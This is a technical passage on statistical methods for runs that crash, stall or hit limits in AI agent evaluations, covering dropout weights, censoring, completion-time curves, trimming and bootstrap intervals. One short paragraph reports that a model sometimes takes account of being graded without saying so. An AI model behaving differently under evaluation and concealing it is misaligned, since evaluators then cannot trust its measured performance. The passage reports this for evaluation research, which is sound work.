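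Runs commonly hang, and the cause may be a broken server or an endless loop in a program the agent wrote. UK AISI lets evaluators close both kinds of run under the same label, "operator termination". Before stopping a run, the operator should record the reason or, better, follow a written rule that another person could apply to the same log.

### Repeats that never took place

Evaluators often plan several runs of each task and skip the later ones when the early results seem clear enough. UK AISI's *Early Stopping* describes how Inspect supports this, for instance by skipping the remaining runs once an agent has consistently solved or failed a task. The log lists every skipped sample and can include the reason.

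The skipped outcomes are missing at random because the decision to skip a run depends only on recorded scores, but a plain average can still be wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task half the time, and the evaluator plans two runs but skips the second if the first succeeds. Half the time, the first run succeeds and the task's average is 100 percent. Otherwise, the first run fails and the average is 0 or 50 percent, with equal probability. The expected average is 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 50 = 62.5 percent, although the true rate is 50 percent.

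Using only the first run of each task removes this bias but wastes data. A statistical model of each task's success rate can use all the runs without modeling the stopping rule, because the rule is ignorable. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* takes a model-based approach with optstop, a tool that continues testing where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise. UK AISI notes that optstop requires tasks to be in random order. If easy tasks came first, an evaluation that stopped early would mostly measure performance on those.

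Unexplained missing runs are a problem for outside readers. Terminal-Bench plotted individual runs for four models on version 3.0, which has 74 tasks, so five runs of each task would make 370. The plots show 370 runs for GPT-5.6 Terra and 369 for Opus 4.8, but 272 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 265 for Fable 5. Terminal-Bench does not explain the difference, so a reader can't tell whether the other runs failed, never took place or are just missing from the plots.

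### What even a detailed log leaves out

The argument for missingness at random assumes that the log contains everything that connects a run's ending with its outcome, but logs often omit memory use. Dening and colleagues saw memory climb to the limit in their failed experiments but had not collected detailed traces that would show why. An agent's transcript similarly shows its commands but not how much memory they used. This omission is harmless if the commands explain the memory use, or if any variation they leave unexplained is random. It causes bias if, for example, an unnoticed fault in the agent's program both uses up memory and would have made the final tests fail.

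Hidden reasoning is a more direct problem for the argument about identical contexts. When a provider withholds the model's reasoning, two runs can look the same to the evaluator while the model is working from different text in each. The model may have found the solution in one run and be about to give up in the other.

Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes account of being graded without saying so. This is less of a threat in theory, because the model computes its internal state from its context, so runs with identical contexts still have identical chances. In practice, a person or program reading the transcript may miss something important.

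The most general objection is that the log is too detailed to use in full. Hardly any two runs of a long task have the same history, so an evaluator can't compare halted and surviving runs with identical logs, and the dropout model has to rely on a summary. *EarlyEval* reduces each partial run to 517 numbers, including counts of edits, the time since the last test, and compressed word frequencies. That is a lot by medical standards, but it leaves out most of what the agent wrote.

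In one example from *EarlyEval*, an agent repairing a software library made its only change to the source code at step 23 of 45, a single line that fixed the bug. A wrong line at that step would have produced the same number of edits, so counting edits can't distinguish the two. *EarlyEval* can also compare the files and names the agent has touched with those in a known solution, but many benchmarks have no published solution, and even when one exists, a wrong edit can mention the right names.

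Suppose that agents with a wrong fix run more tests afterward and therefore run out of memory more often. The outcomes of the crashed runs are missing at random given the full log, because the log contains the fix. They are missing not at random given only the number of edits, because among runs with the same number of edits, those that were going to fail still crash more often. A detailed log therefore makes the missing-at-random assumption plausible only if the dropout model captures the details that predict both crashing and failure.

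Outside analysts may not have the logs they need. To deter cheating, the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard requires submitters to provide transcripts of all passing runs, but not of runs that failed or halted. An analyst with only the transcripts of passing runs can't tell how the halted runs differed, and so can't estimate a dropout weight.

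## Fixed limits and the runs that no weight can recover

Many long runs end because they reach a limit on time, steps or tokens that the evaluator set in advance. Statisticians call this administrative censoring, because the study's schedule, rather than anything about the patient, ends the observation. Such runs count as failures if the estimand is "success within the limit", but their outcomes are missing if the evaluator wants to know how often the agent would succeed with more time.

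Outcomes cut off by a fixed time limit are missing at random. A 90-minute limit stops every run still going at minute 90, so the stop adds no information about a run beyond what is already in its log. Positivity, however, fails completely. If nothing else ends runs early, the chance that an unfinished run remains under observation is 1 up to minute 90 and 0 afterward, whatever its history. The dropout weight is the inverse of that chance, so it equals 1 before the limit, where there is nothing to correct, and is undefined after it.

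In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 600 were on track after an hour, 400 were stuck, and the true success rate was 50 percent. Some of the stuck runs survived the crashes and could stand in for the others. Now suppose instead that a limit halts all 400 stuck runs because none of them can finish in time. Of the on-track runs, 540 finish as before and 378 succeed. The weighted estimate is

(378 / 0.9) / (540 / 0.9) = 420 / 600 = 70 percent.

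That is the success rate of the on-track runs alone. Dividing by all 1,000 runs instead counts every stuck run as a failure and gives 42 percent. The log isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth. It would look the same if 80 percent of the stuck runs would have succeeded, which would make the true rate 74 percent. The problem isn't visible in the weights either, since they are all 1.1, which is not unusual.

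A small but nonzero chance of remaining under observation at least shows up as imprecision in the estimate. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) derives the variance that each weighted case contributes to an estimate of *S*, the share of cases that last beyond some time. The variance is *S*/*G* − *S*², where *G* is the chance that a case is still under observation at that time. When *S* is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 if *G* is 1 and 4.75 if *G* is 0.1, so an evaluator would need 19 times as many runs for the same precision. The variance grows without bound as *G* approaches zero.

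In PROBE, Lotan and colleagues guarantee positivity by keeping the chance of observing a run up to its predicted bound at or above a fixed minimum. Setting the same limit for every run doesn't guarantee this, even if it uses as much computation. PROBE's target is also easier to estimate than the success rate with no limit, since it only requires knowing whether a run succeeded by its bound.

### Success before the limit

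An evaluator who ran an agent for 90 minutes can still report how often it had succeeded by minute 30, 60 or any other time up to the limit. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) does this for single answers to mathematics problems. Ten model configurations each answered 2,787 problems ten times, with a cap of 4,096 tokens per answer. On one problem, finding the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one attempt and a wrong one after 3,032 in another. In a third attempt, it was still calculating when it reached the cap.

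At any budget up to the cap, an answer is correct, incorrect or unfinished. Accuracy among finished answers is the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being finished. The set of finished answers changes with the budget, so this accuracy can rise or fall even if no individual answer changes.

Leaving out unfinished answers also distorts comparisons between models. When the weaker Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models failed, they mostly gave wrong answers. Several stronger models, including Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, wrote longer answers, and their failures more often came from running out of tokens. Discarding those failures would favor the stronger models.

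Jiang and colleagues read off results for smaller budgets by assuming that a lower cap would not change what the model writes. This assumption is less safe for agents that know their limit. An agent with 30 minutes may choose a quick approach that it would reject if it had 90. Its success rate by minute 30 of a 90-minute run can therefore differ from its success rate under a 30-minute limit.

### Completion-time curves

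If some runs crash before the limit, simply counting finished runs no longer gives the share that finish by a given moment. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of runs that would still be unfinished at each moment if none had crashed. The method divides time into short periods, finds the share of ongoing runs that last through each period without finishing, and multiplies these shares together.

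In an invented example, an agent makes 100 runs with a 90-minute limit, and a server failure ends 10 unfinished runs at minute 30.

| Period | Runs going at the start | Runs that finish | Estimated share unfinished at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 minutes | 100 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 70 | 21 | 0.80 × 49/70 = 0.56 |
| 60 to 90 minutes | 49 | 7 | 0.56 × 42/49 = 0.48 |

The curve shows an estimated 52 percent of runs finishing by minute 90. Counting the crashed runs as unfinished would give 48 percent, and discarding them would give 53 percent.

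Dropout weights give the same answer. At minute 30, 80 runs were unfinished and 70 of them survived the server failure, so each survivor has a weight of 80/70. The 28 later completions then count as 32, and adding the 20 earlier completions gives 52. Kubota and colleagues explain that Kaplan–Meier curves rest on the assumption that the time of censoring is independent of the time of the event. If stuck runs crash more often, an evaluator needs weights that depend on each run's history.

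*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark* computes confidence intervals for such curves with Greenwood's formula, which adds up the uncertainty from each period. In the example, the share unfinished at minute 90 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 38 to 58 percent.

The curve ends at the limit but falls below one half before then, so the median completion time lies between 60 and 90 minutes. The mean is unknown because it depends on how long the remaining 48 percent would take.

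### Finishing and succeeding

A run that submits a wrong answer has finished and will never succeed. If an evaluator estimating a curve for the time to success treats such runs as censored, like crashes, the estimate assumes that they could still have succeeded later, at the same rate as the runs still going.

Suppose that in the first hour 40 of 100 runs submit correct work and 40 submit incorrect work. In the second hour, 10 of the remaining 20 succeed and 10 fail. The actual success rate is 50 percent. A Kaplan–Meier calculation that censors the incorrect submissions estimates the share without a success as 60/100 × 10/20, or 30 percent, which implies a success rate of 70 percent.

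Jiang and colleagues avoid this error by treating correct and incorrect completion as competing events. For each period, they multiply the share of answers still unfinished by the rate at which unfinished answers become correct, then add the results. In the example, that gives 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The set-up that Lotan and colleagues study has no such competing event. A checker examines the agent's work after every interaction, and the run continues until the work passes or the budget runs out. A wrong attempt leads to another, so finishing and succeeding happen at the same time. If the agent can never complete the task, the time to success is infinite.

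### Average times and the slowest runs

The restricted mean is a close substitute for the mean completion time that doesn't require data from beyond the limit. It is the average time when every run that lasts longer than a fixed horizon is counted as ending at the horizon. It equals the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to that point. Kubota and colleagues stress that the horizon is part of the quantity's definition, not a setting to tune.

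Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, report a restricted mean from a survival analysis of 84,540 agent runs. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a reward of 1 and end the run, or keep waiting for a reward of 2. They treated giving in as the event and runs that lasted all 20 steps as censored. The restricted mean waiting time was 16.47 steps.

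In more than four in five runs, the agent never gave in, so the median time to giving in can't be observed. Bogdanov and colleagues list a median of 17 steps, but that can't be the median over all runs. They also model the chance that the agent gives in at each step, given that it has not already done so. The model has a separate term for every step, so the risk can rise and fall freely, but the model can't predict the risk at step 21.

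This hardly matters for the original question. The game ends at step 20, and an agent that has waited until then collects the larger reward, so its outcome is known even though it is labeled "censored" in the calculation. The outcome would be missing only if someone wanted to know how the agent would behave in a longer game.

Some comparisons drop the runs that hit a limit instead of counting them at the limit. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), which tests ways of condensing an agent's transcript, leaves runs that reached the time limit out of its comparisons of resource use. On Terminal-Bench, such runs made up a substantial share of the unsolved attempts. Dropping them can reverse a ranking. Suppose one method always takes 60 minutes, while another takes 40 minutes in half its runs and hits a 90-minute limit in the rest. Without the capped runs, the second method seems faster, at 40 minutes,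 but its restricted mean, which counts those runs at 90 minutes, is 65 minutes.

The same issue affects the human times behind METR's time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most task lengths are the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded, which leaves out those who gave up or failed. If three people finish in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, the task's length is 3 hours. If two others gave up but would have needed 10 and 12 hours, the geometric mean for all five would be about 5 hours.

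Recording a task as shorter than it is understates the time horizon of an agent that can do it. METR also thinks its human times are probably longer than experts would need, because the people it hired had less background on each task than someone doing similar work in their job. These errors bias the time horizon in opposite directions, so their combined effect is unclear.

### Extending a curve past the limit

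An evaluator has to assume a hazard to draw any conclusions about later times. For completion times, the hazard is the rate at which ongoing runs finish. In the Kaplan–Meier example, it was 30 percent in the second half hour and 14 percent in the third.

If the share of unfinished runs that finish in each half hour stayed at 14 percent, 70 percent of all runs would finish within three hours. If that share halved in each further half hour, 58 percent would. If every remaining run was caught in a loop, the total would stay at 52 percent. All three assumptions fit the first 90 minutes equally well.

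The simplest assumption is a constant hazard. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to METR's data on 170 tasks. His hazard is the chance that an agent fails during each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would take, not the rate at which runs finish. If this chance is constant, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

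The model also predicts that the task length an agent completes 80 percent of the time is 0.32 times the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. About half succeeded at 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6 percent would succeed at 12 hours, but more than 20 percent did.

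Ord later changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably fail at a lower rate later in a task, so the constant-hazard model is too pessimistic about long tasks and too optimistic about short ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) summarizes the fits behind this change, which use a Weibull curve, exp[−(*t*/*s*)^κ], where *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is less than 1. Estimates of κ for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9.

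That range greatly affects extrapolation. If an agent completes tasks of a certain length half the time, a constant hazard implies 6 percent success on tasks four times as long. A κ of 0.9 implies 9 percent, and a κ of 0.6 implies 20 percent.

Zhao shows that we can't infer from these curves that the hazard falls within a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 90 percent chance in each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks of every length are easy, it completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first, although the hazard never changes within a task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

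Results on short tasks can't necessarily fill in the missing part of a long one either, because the early part of a long task can be harder than the same work on its own. Zhao had the model Qwen3-8B compute chains of 24 or 48 simple calculations that began with the same 24. It got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps wrong more often when the chain had 96. Much of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and real tasks may behave differently.

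Jiang and colleagues tested a constant hazard more directly, for completion within a single answer. They predicted how often at least one of up to ten attempts would be correct at various token budgets. The full model's predictions missed the observed rates by 0.9 percentage points on average, compared with 6.4 points when the hazards were constant. At 128 tokens, the constant-hazard version predicted a success within ten attempts 8 percent of the time, but the observed rate was 0.4 percent. These errors could be measured because they fell within the observed budget, whereas there would be no data to reveal errors beyond the cap.

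### Scoring an agent's confidence

Administrative censoring also complicates the evaluation of agents' confidence. Some agents report at each step how likely they think they are to succeed. Raghu and colleagues want to score those reports against the eventual outcome, but a run that hits the step limit has none. Their method for such runs rests on two assumptions:

- Given the task, the moment at which an outside rule would stop the run is independent of the moment at which its outcome would become settled.
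- Given the history up to the stop, the fact that the run was stopped there carries no further information about its outcome.

A step limit fixed in advance satisfies both. The second is a version of missingness at random.

Even so, the assumptions don't supply the missing outcome. If an agent reports a probability *F* of success and the run finishes, its logarithmic score is ln *F* after a success and ln(1 − *F*) after a failure. For a stopped run, Raghu and colleagues replace this with

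*q* ln *F* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *F*),

where *q* is the chance that the run would have succeeded from the point where it stopped. No run in the data continues past that point, so *q* has to come from elsewhere. When they have no estimate, they set it to zero.

Raghu and colleagues prove that, under this shortcut, an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its chance of succeeding within the limit rather than its chance of succeeding eventually. In clinical trial terms, the shortcut replaces a hypothetical estimand with a composite one.

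How much this matters depends on how often the limit stops runs. In their data, it stopped 1 of 278 runs on a customer-service benchmark that allowed 50 steps, but 458 of 2,000 on a question-answering benchmark that allowed 7. On WebShop, the simulated store, a 30-step limit stopped 145 of 500 runs, while 163 runs completed.

Every run that hit the limit lasted 30 steps, while the completed runs averaged 9.88. An analysis of only the completed runs would therefore leave out all of the longest attempts. The agent's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups, so it gave little indication of which runs would hit the limit.

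Adding the 145 limited runs, with *q* set to zero, raised the average score from −0.816 to −0.657, where 0 is perfect. The agent's reported probabilities were mostly low after recalibration, so counting the extra runs as failures made these probabilities look accurate, even though the agent had not become better at judging its chances. Another measure of confidence, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, averaged above 50 percent, and its score fell by about 2 points.

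Raghu and colleagues excluded the other 192 runs because the agent's malformed output had ended them. An agent that writes commands the harness can't read may also be struggling with the task, so treating these endings like a fixed limit would hide a difference between the runs. When they included the malformed runs as a check, the score rose by about 0.04. The remedy they name for such endings is inverse probability of censoring weights, or methods that combine these weights with a model of the outcome.

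That remedy is plausible for WebShop's malformed runs, whose endings violate the assumptions, provided that agents with similar transcripts sometimes produced readable commands and finished. It can't help with the 145 runs that hit the limit, even though their endings satisfy the assumptions.

### Limits that rarely bind

Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by setting limits that few runs reach. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has an eight-hour limit. To choose it, the benchmark's makers ran the tasks with far more resources than seemed necessary, then looked for a setting that would not affect the final scores. They report that frontier models now rarely or never reach the limit, and that version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, most unsuccessful runs timed out.

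A generous limit makes "success within the limit" and "success with unlimited time" nearly the same quantity, so the choice between them matters less. It also costs more to run, because an agent making no progress can continue until the limit. Even a generous limit can cut off some models' runs. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes timed out even with eight hours, and its running times varied widely. Its score may therefore still partly reflect its speed, while the scores of faster models do not.

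Changing a limit also breaks comparisons with older results, so Terminal-Bench requires new runs whenever it changes the resources available to agents. Old logs can't replace these runs because they don't show what the agents would have done with the extra time.

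## Estimating the weights from agent logs, and how accurate they are

When a limit doesn't end every unfinished run, some runs continue past the point where similar ones crashed, so dropout weights can be used. In the examples so far, the chance of finishing came from counting runs in two groups. Real run histories vary too much for that, so an evaluator needs a statistical model of halting. The procedure below adapts Stefan and Pullenayegum's method for patients to agent runs.

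### From a log to a weight

The evaluator starts with a list of every run the harness launched and uses the estimand to decide which endings count as dropout. If the estimand is success within the time limit on a server that never crashed, crashes count as dropout, while runs that submit or reach the limit have outcomes.

The next step is to split each run into short blocks of, say, ten minutes and build a table with one row per block. Each row records what the log showed at the start of the block and whether the run crashed before the block ended. A run adds no rows after it ends.

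The evaluator then fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no events, to all the rows. If *p* is the chance of a crash during a block, the model could be

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*₁ × tokens used + *b*₂ × last score + *b*₃ × recent errors + a term for the task.

For one invented run that submits at the end of its fourth block, the fitted model might give these figures:

| Block | Tokens used | Last score | Recent errors | Chance of a crash | Chance of lasting this long |
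|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none yet | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.8 million | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.9 million | 0.2 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 3.1 million | 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

The last column is the product of the chances of surviving each block: 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.85. The run's final score gets a weight of 1/0.85, or about 1.2. If the evaluator also wants to average scores that the agent checked at irregular times, each of those scores needs an intensity weight as well.

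The task term is hard to estimate because each task has few runs. METR launches six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. If none of a task's six runs crashed, a model with a separate term for each task would estimate that task's chance of a crash at zero, which is too confident. An evaluator can pull the task terms toward a common average, or replace them with features such as the task's category and memory allowance. The model also needs to have few parameters, because if 5 percent of 1,000 runs crash, there are only 50 crashes to fit it to.

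Tompkins, Dubin and Wallace (2024), in *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting*, used simulations to test which variables a visit model needs. With a true treatment effect of 0.5, the estimate was 0.11 too high when the model left out a variable that affected both the visits and the outcome, and 0.04 too high when the model included it. Adding a variable that affected only one of the two did no noticeable harm, so they recommend including a variable when in doubt. In models of who gets treated, however, they note that variables that predict only the treatment can make the estimates less precise. A dropout model is therefore worth checking for predictors, such as the name of the host machine, that make the weights much more variable.

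Logs also have missing values, such as the last score of a run that hasn't reached its first check. *Advances in the Analysis of Irregular Longitudinal Data Using Inverse Intensity Weighting*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, compared ways of handling missing predictors in visit models and found that none worked best in every case. For agents, "no score yet" is informative, so it makes sense to give it its own category.

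### Stabilising and trimming

Weights for late scores tend to be large because many runs have ended by then. The factor *h* in the combined weight stabilises the weights, and when *h* depends on elapsed time, it removes this inflation shared by late scores. In the STAR\*D depression trial, Stefan and Pullenayegum took *h* from a smooth curve of the inverse weights over time.

Stabilising the weights does not change a single success rate across a whole benchmark, because a factor shared by all runs cancels. Using each task's own completion rate as the factor would shrink the weights on crash-prone tasks and leave them underrepresented again.

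Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size gives a rough idea of the cost:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

In the example of a thousand runs on one task, 540 finished runs have a weight of 1/0.9 and 160 have a weight of 2.5. The formula gives these 700 runs an effective sample size of 600, which is a modest loss. The loss is much larger if 500 runs have no chance of crashing and another 500 have a 1 percent chance of finishing. About 505 runs then finish, five of them with a weight of 100, and the effective sample size is only about 20.

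Trimming limits the damage by capping the largest weights, often at the 95th or 99th percentile. (Some authors call this truncation and use "trimming" for removing the cases altogether.) The cap brings back some of the bias. If the evaluator in the thousand-run example capped all weights at 1.5, the estimate would be

(378 / 0.9 + 32 × 1.5) / (540 / 0.9 + 160 × 1.5) = 468 / 840 = 55.7 percent,

more than halfway from the true 50 percent back to the completed-runs figure of 58.6 percent. A cap at the 95th percentile would change nothing here, since almost a quarter of the finished runs share the largest weight.

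*Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* warns that capping can also change the estimand. For agents, the average with capped weights would describe a set of runs with fewer struggling ones than the agent had. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* calls its 95th-percentile cutoff somewhat arbitrary and suggests lowering the cap in steps to choose one. If the success rate changes a lot as the cap is lowered, a few runs are largely determining the result, and the evaluator should report the full range of estimates.

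Capping the weights sometimes makes little difference. Tompkins and colleagues studied drinking water and malaria among children in Uganda, weighting for both clinic visits and type of water source. The largest weight was 13.2. Capping the weights at the 95th percentile, 3.83, changed the estimated odds ratio for unprotected water sources only from 1.53 to 1.51.

### Resampling tasks, not runs

The weights are estimates, so a confidence interval has to allow for errors in them. Stefan and Pullenayegum recommend the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many resampled versions of the data. For a benchmark, the evaluator randomly draws as many tasks as the original contains, with replacement, and keeps all the runs of each task drawn. The evaluator then refits the dropout model, recomputes and trims the weights, and calculates the average. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95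 percent of the averages forms the interval.

Drawing whole tasks matters because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a benchmark has 170 such tasks with six runs each, and the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. Treating all 1,020 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while allowing for the differences between tasks gives 3.3.

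This treats the tasks as a sample from a wider population. An evaluator who only cares about these particular tasks can resample runs within each task instead, which gives a narrower interval.

Crashes also come in clusters. A single failure can end every run on a machine, and UK AISI mentions provider outages that interrupt most of an evaluation's samples. Suppose 1,000 runs are spread evenly over ten hosts and one host fails, ending 100 runs. The estimated chance of losing a run is 10 percent, but it is based on one failure among ten hosts, so its 95 percent interval runs from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. Treating the 100 lost runs as independent events would wrongly narrow that interval to about 8 to 12 percent.

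The malaria study had a similar problem, because children in the same household share genes and surroundings. Tompkins and colleagues kept one randomly chosen child per household, which left 287. Keeping one run per host would discard too much data, but an evaluator can instead run the bootstrap twice, once resampling tasks and once resampling hosts, and report the wider interval. Spreading each task's runs over several hosts also helps, because a single host failure then can't remove all of them.

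### Restarts as hidden weights

METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day but often need restarting because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. As the thousand-run example showed, restarting each crashed run until it finishes does not remove the bias, and it gives the same expected result as weighting by task alone.

Suppose an evaluator plans *n* runs of a task, *f* of them finish, and *s* of those succeed. Weighting by task means counting each finished run *n*/*f* times, so the task contributes *n* × *s*/*f* successes. If the evaluator instead restarts runs that end early until *n* have finished, the expected number of successes is again *n* × *s*/*f*, because *s*/*f* estimates the success rate of runs that finish. Both methods therefore gave 58.6 percent in the example, not 50.

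Restarts do have an advantage in precision, since they supply new runs instead of counting old ones more than once. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, so a restart is close to a fresh draw. A stuck run that crashes may well come back as an on-track run that finishes, which is how the bias arises. (UK AISI's list of changes to Inspect also mentions retries that resume from the latest checkpoint. These continue the same run, so they don't replace it with a fresh draw.)

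Fixing the cause of the crashes removes the bias only if the evaluator repeats all the runs. If the evaluator restarts only the 300 crashed runs on a repaired server, about 150 succeed. Adding the 410 earlier successes gives a success rate of 56 percent, which is still biased because the 700 runs that finished before the repair are a selected group.

Where the fault can't be fixed, the evaluator can keep the restarts and still use dropout weights by treating every attempt as a run. Getting 1,000 finished runs takes about 1,429 attempts, of which 857 are on track after an hour and 571 are stuck. About 540 on-track attempts and 46 stuck ones finish and succeed. Dividing by the chances of finishing gives

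(540 / 0.9 + 46 / 0.4) / 1,429 = 50 percent.

Crash-prone tasks will have more attempts than others, so on a benchmark with many tasks the evaluator should calculate this rate for each task and then average the rates, giving each task equal weight.

### Simulations with known answers

Stefan and Pullenayegum tested their weights on simulated data sets of 200 patients, whose average symptom score fell over time. They estimated the area under the average score curve, knowing that the true value was about 163. Patients with higher scores were more likely to drop out at a visit.

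The three cases get harder as more patients drop out and dropout depends more strongly on the score. In the easiest case, 20 percent of patients dropped out, and each extra point on the score multiplied the odds of dropping out by about 1.6. In the second case, 60 percent dropped out and the factor was 2.7. In the third, 80 percent dropped out and the factor was 4.5.

In the table below, the spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across 1,000 data sets. The typical error is the square root of bias² + spread². Coverage is the share of 95 percent bootstrap intervals that contained the true value.

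| Dropout | Weights | Bias | Spread | Typical error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Both, untrimmed | −0.19 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 96% |
| 20% | Both, trimmed at 99th percentile | −0.60 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 95% |
| 20% | Intensity only, trimmed | −1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 87% |
| 60% | Both, untrimmed | −1.3 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 84% |
| 60% | Both, trimmed at 99th percentile | −3.0 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 84% |
| 60% | Intensity only, trimmed | −5.3 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 37% |
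| 80% | Both, untrimmed | −3.4 | 14 | 14 | 78% |
| 80% | Both, trimmed at 99th percentile | −5.4 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 78% |
| 80% | Intensity only, trimmed | −8.1 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 29% |

The untrimmed dropout weights had the least bias in every case, but also the largest typical error. With 200 patients, ignoring dropout would usually have given an estimate closer to the truth than using both weights without trimming. Trimming at the 99th percentile gave the smallest typical error in all three cases, but increased the bias.

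Ignoring dropout is still risky because it gives narrow intervals around a wrong answer, and more data doesn't fix this. In simulations with up to 2,000 patients, the bias from ignoring dropout remained as the sample grew and the intervals' coverage got worse, while the bias of the combined weights shrank toward zero.

Even the bootstrap underestimated the uncertainty in the harder cases. With 80 percent dropout and no trimming, its standard error averaged 8.2, while the actual spread of the estimates was 14. This is probably because a few rare survivors should carry very large weights, and the bootstrap can't account for their effect when a data set happens to contain none of them. The simpler standard errors, which ignore uncertainty in the weights, did even worse, with coverage of 69 percent. Results also depend on the set-up. In a second scenario, with a different curve and more dropout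 among patients with low scores, coverage of the untrimmed weights was 93 percent at 60 percent dropout and 85 percent at 80 percent dropout.

The results for the easiest case are encouraging for agent evaluations, since many benchmarks lose a fifth of their runs or fewer. But runs of the same task are so alike that the information in 1,000 runs on 170 tasks is probably closer to that from 200 patients than from 1,000. In the simulation, dropout also depended on a score that was recorded at each visit, whereas evaluators may not have a record of what makes their runs end early.

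### The depression trial again

Stefan and Pullenayegum then applied both weights to the first stage of STAR\*D, in which about 4,000 patients took the antidepressant citalopram. The outcome was a symptom score from 0 to 27. The recommended visits were at weeks 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12, but patients often came early or late, and some moved on to the next treatment before week 12 because they had side effects or weren't improving.

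The trial recorded why patients left, so Stefan and Pullenayegum could treat dropout as informative only when it might be related to symptoms. Their dropout model used weekly rows with each patient's starting score and the percentage change since then, and it allowed the effect of that change to vary over time. They capped the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

Adding the dropout weight made little difference for the first four weeks. After that, the estimated average symptoms were somewhat worse than with the intensity weight alone, though the two curves came closer again near week 12. This makes sense because patients who weren't getting better were more likely to leave, and ignoring them makes the drug look slightly more effective. But the true curve is unknown, so we can't confirm from the trial that the dropout weight made the estimate more accurate.

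### Why another study found little benefit

Tompkins and colleagues were more pessimistic. They simulated studies of a treatment in which people differed in how often they visited, whether they were treated and when they dropped out, and they multiplied three weights to correct for these differences. Adding the dropout weight generally reduced the bias a little, but it also made the estimates more variable, and many remained biased. In some settings, using no weights worked better. They attribute the remaining bias to the visit weights, which they argue can't be estimated properly when dropout is informative.

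Stefan and Pullenayegum suspect a different cause. In these simulations, dropout depended only on characteristics fixed at the start, whereas in their own it depended on an outcome that changed over time. This can't be the whole explanation, since correct weights should also remove bias when dropout depends on fixed characteristics.

Having too few people left in the study probably contributed. Under the formula Tompkins and colleagues used for the setting with the strongest dropout, an untreated person with average characteristics had about a 7 percent chance of still being in the study halfway through, and about a 1 in 30,000 chance at the end. With 50 to 500 people per data set, almost no such people remained to receive extra weight.

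Coulombe and Yang (2024), in *Multiply robust estimation of marginal structural models in observational studies*, found a clearer benefit from dropout weights. In their simulations, dropout depended on the same variables as visits did, including some that changed over time. The weights reduced their estimator's largest bias from 0.31 to 0.14, with a true effect of 1. This fits Stefan and Pullenayegum's explanation, but the two sets of simulations also differ in other ways.

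If the time-varying causes matter most, agent runs are a promising case, because much of what leads to a crash happens during the run.

Tompkins and colleagues avoided using dropout weights in the malaria study by ending everyone's follow-up at six months. At most 1.5 percent of the children had left before then for reasons that might be related to malaria. An evaluator with intermediate scores could likewise report results from an early hour of each run, before most crashes, but those results would describe performance on shorter runs.

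### Adding a model of the outcome

Weighting with a wrong dropout model can increase bias. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, which concerns studies that use genetic variants to estimate causes of disease, simulated weighting with a model that omitted an important variable. When selection was weak, the weighted estimates were more biased than the unweighted ones.

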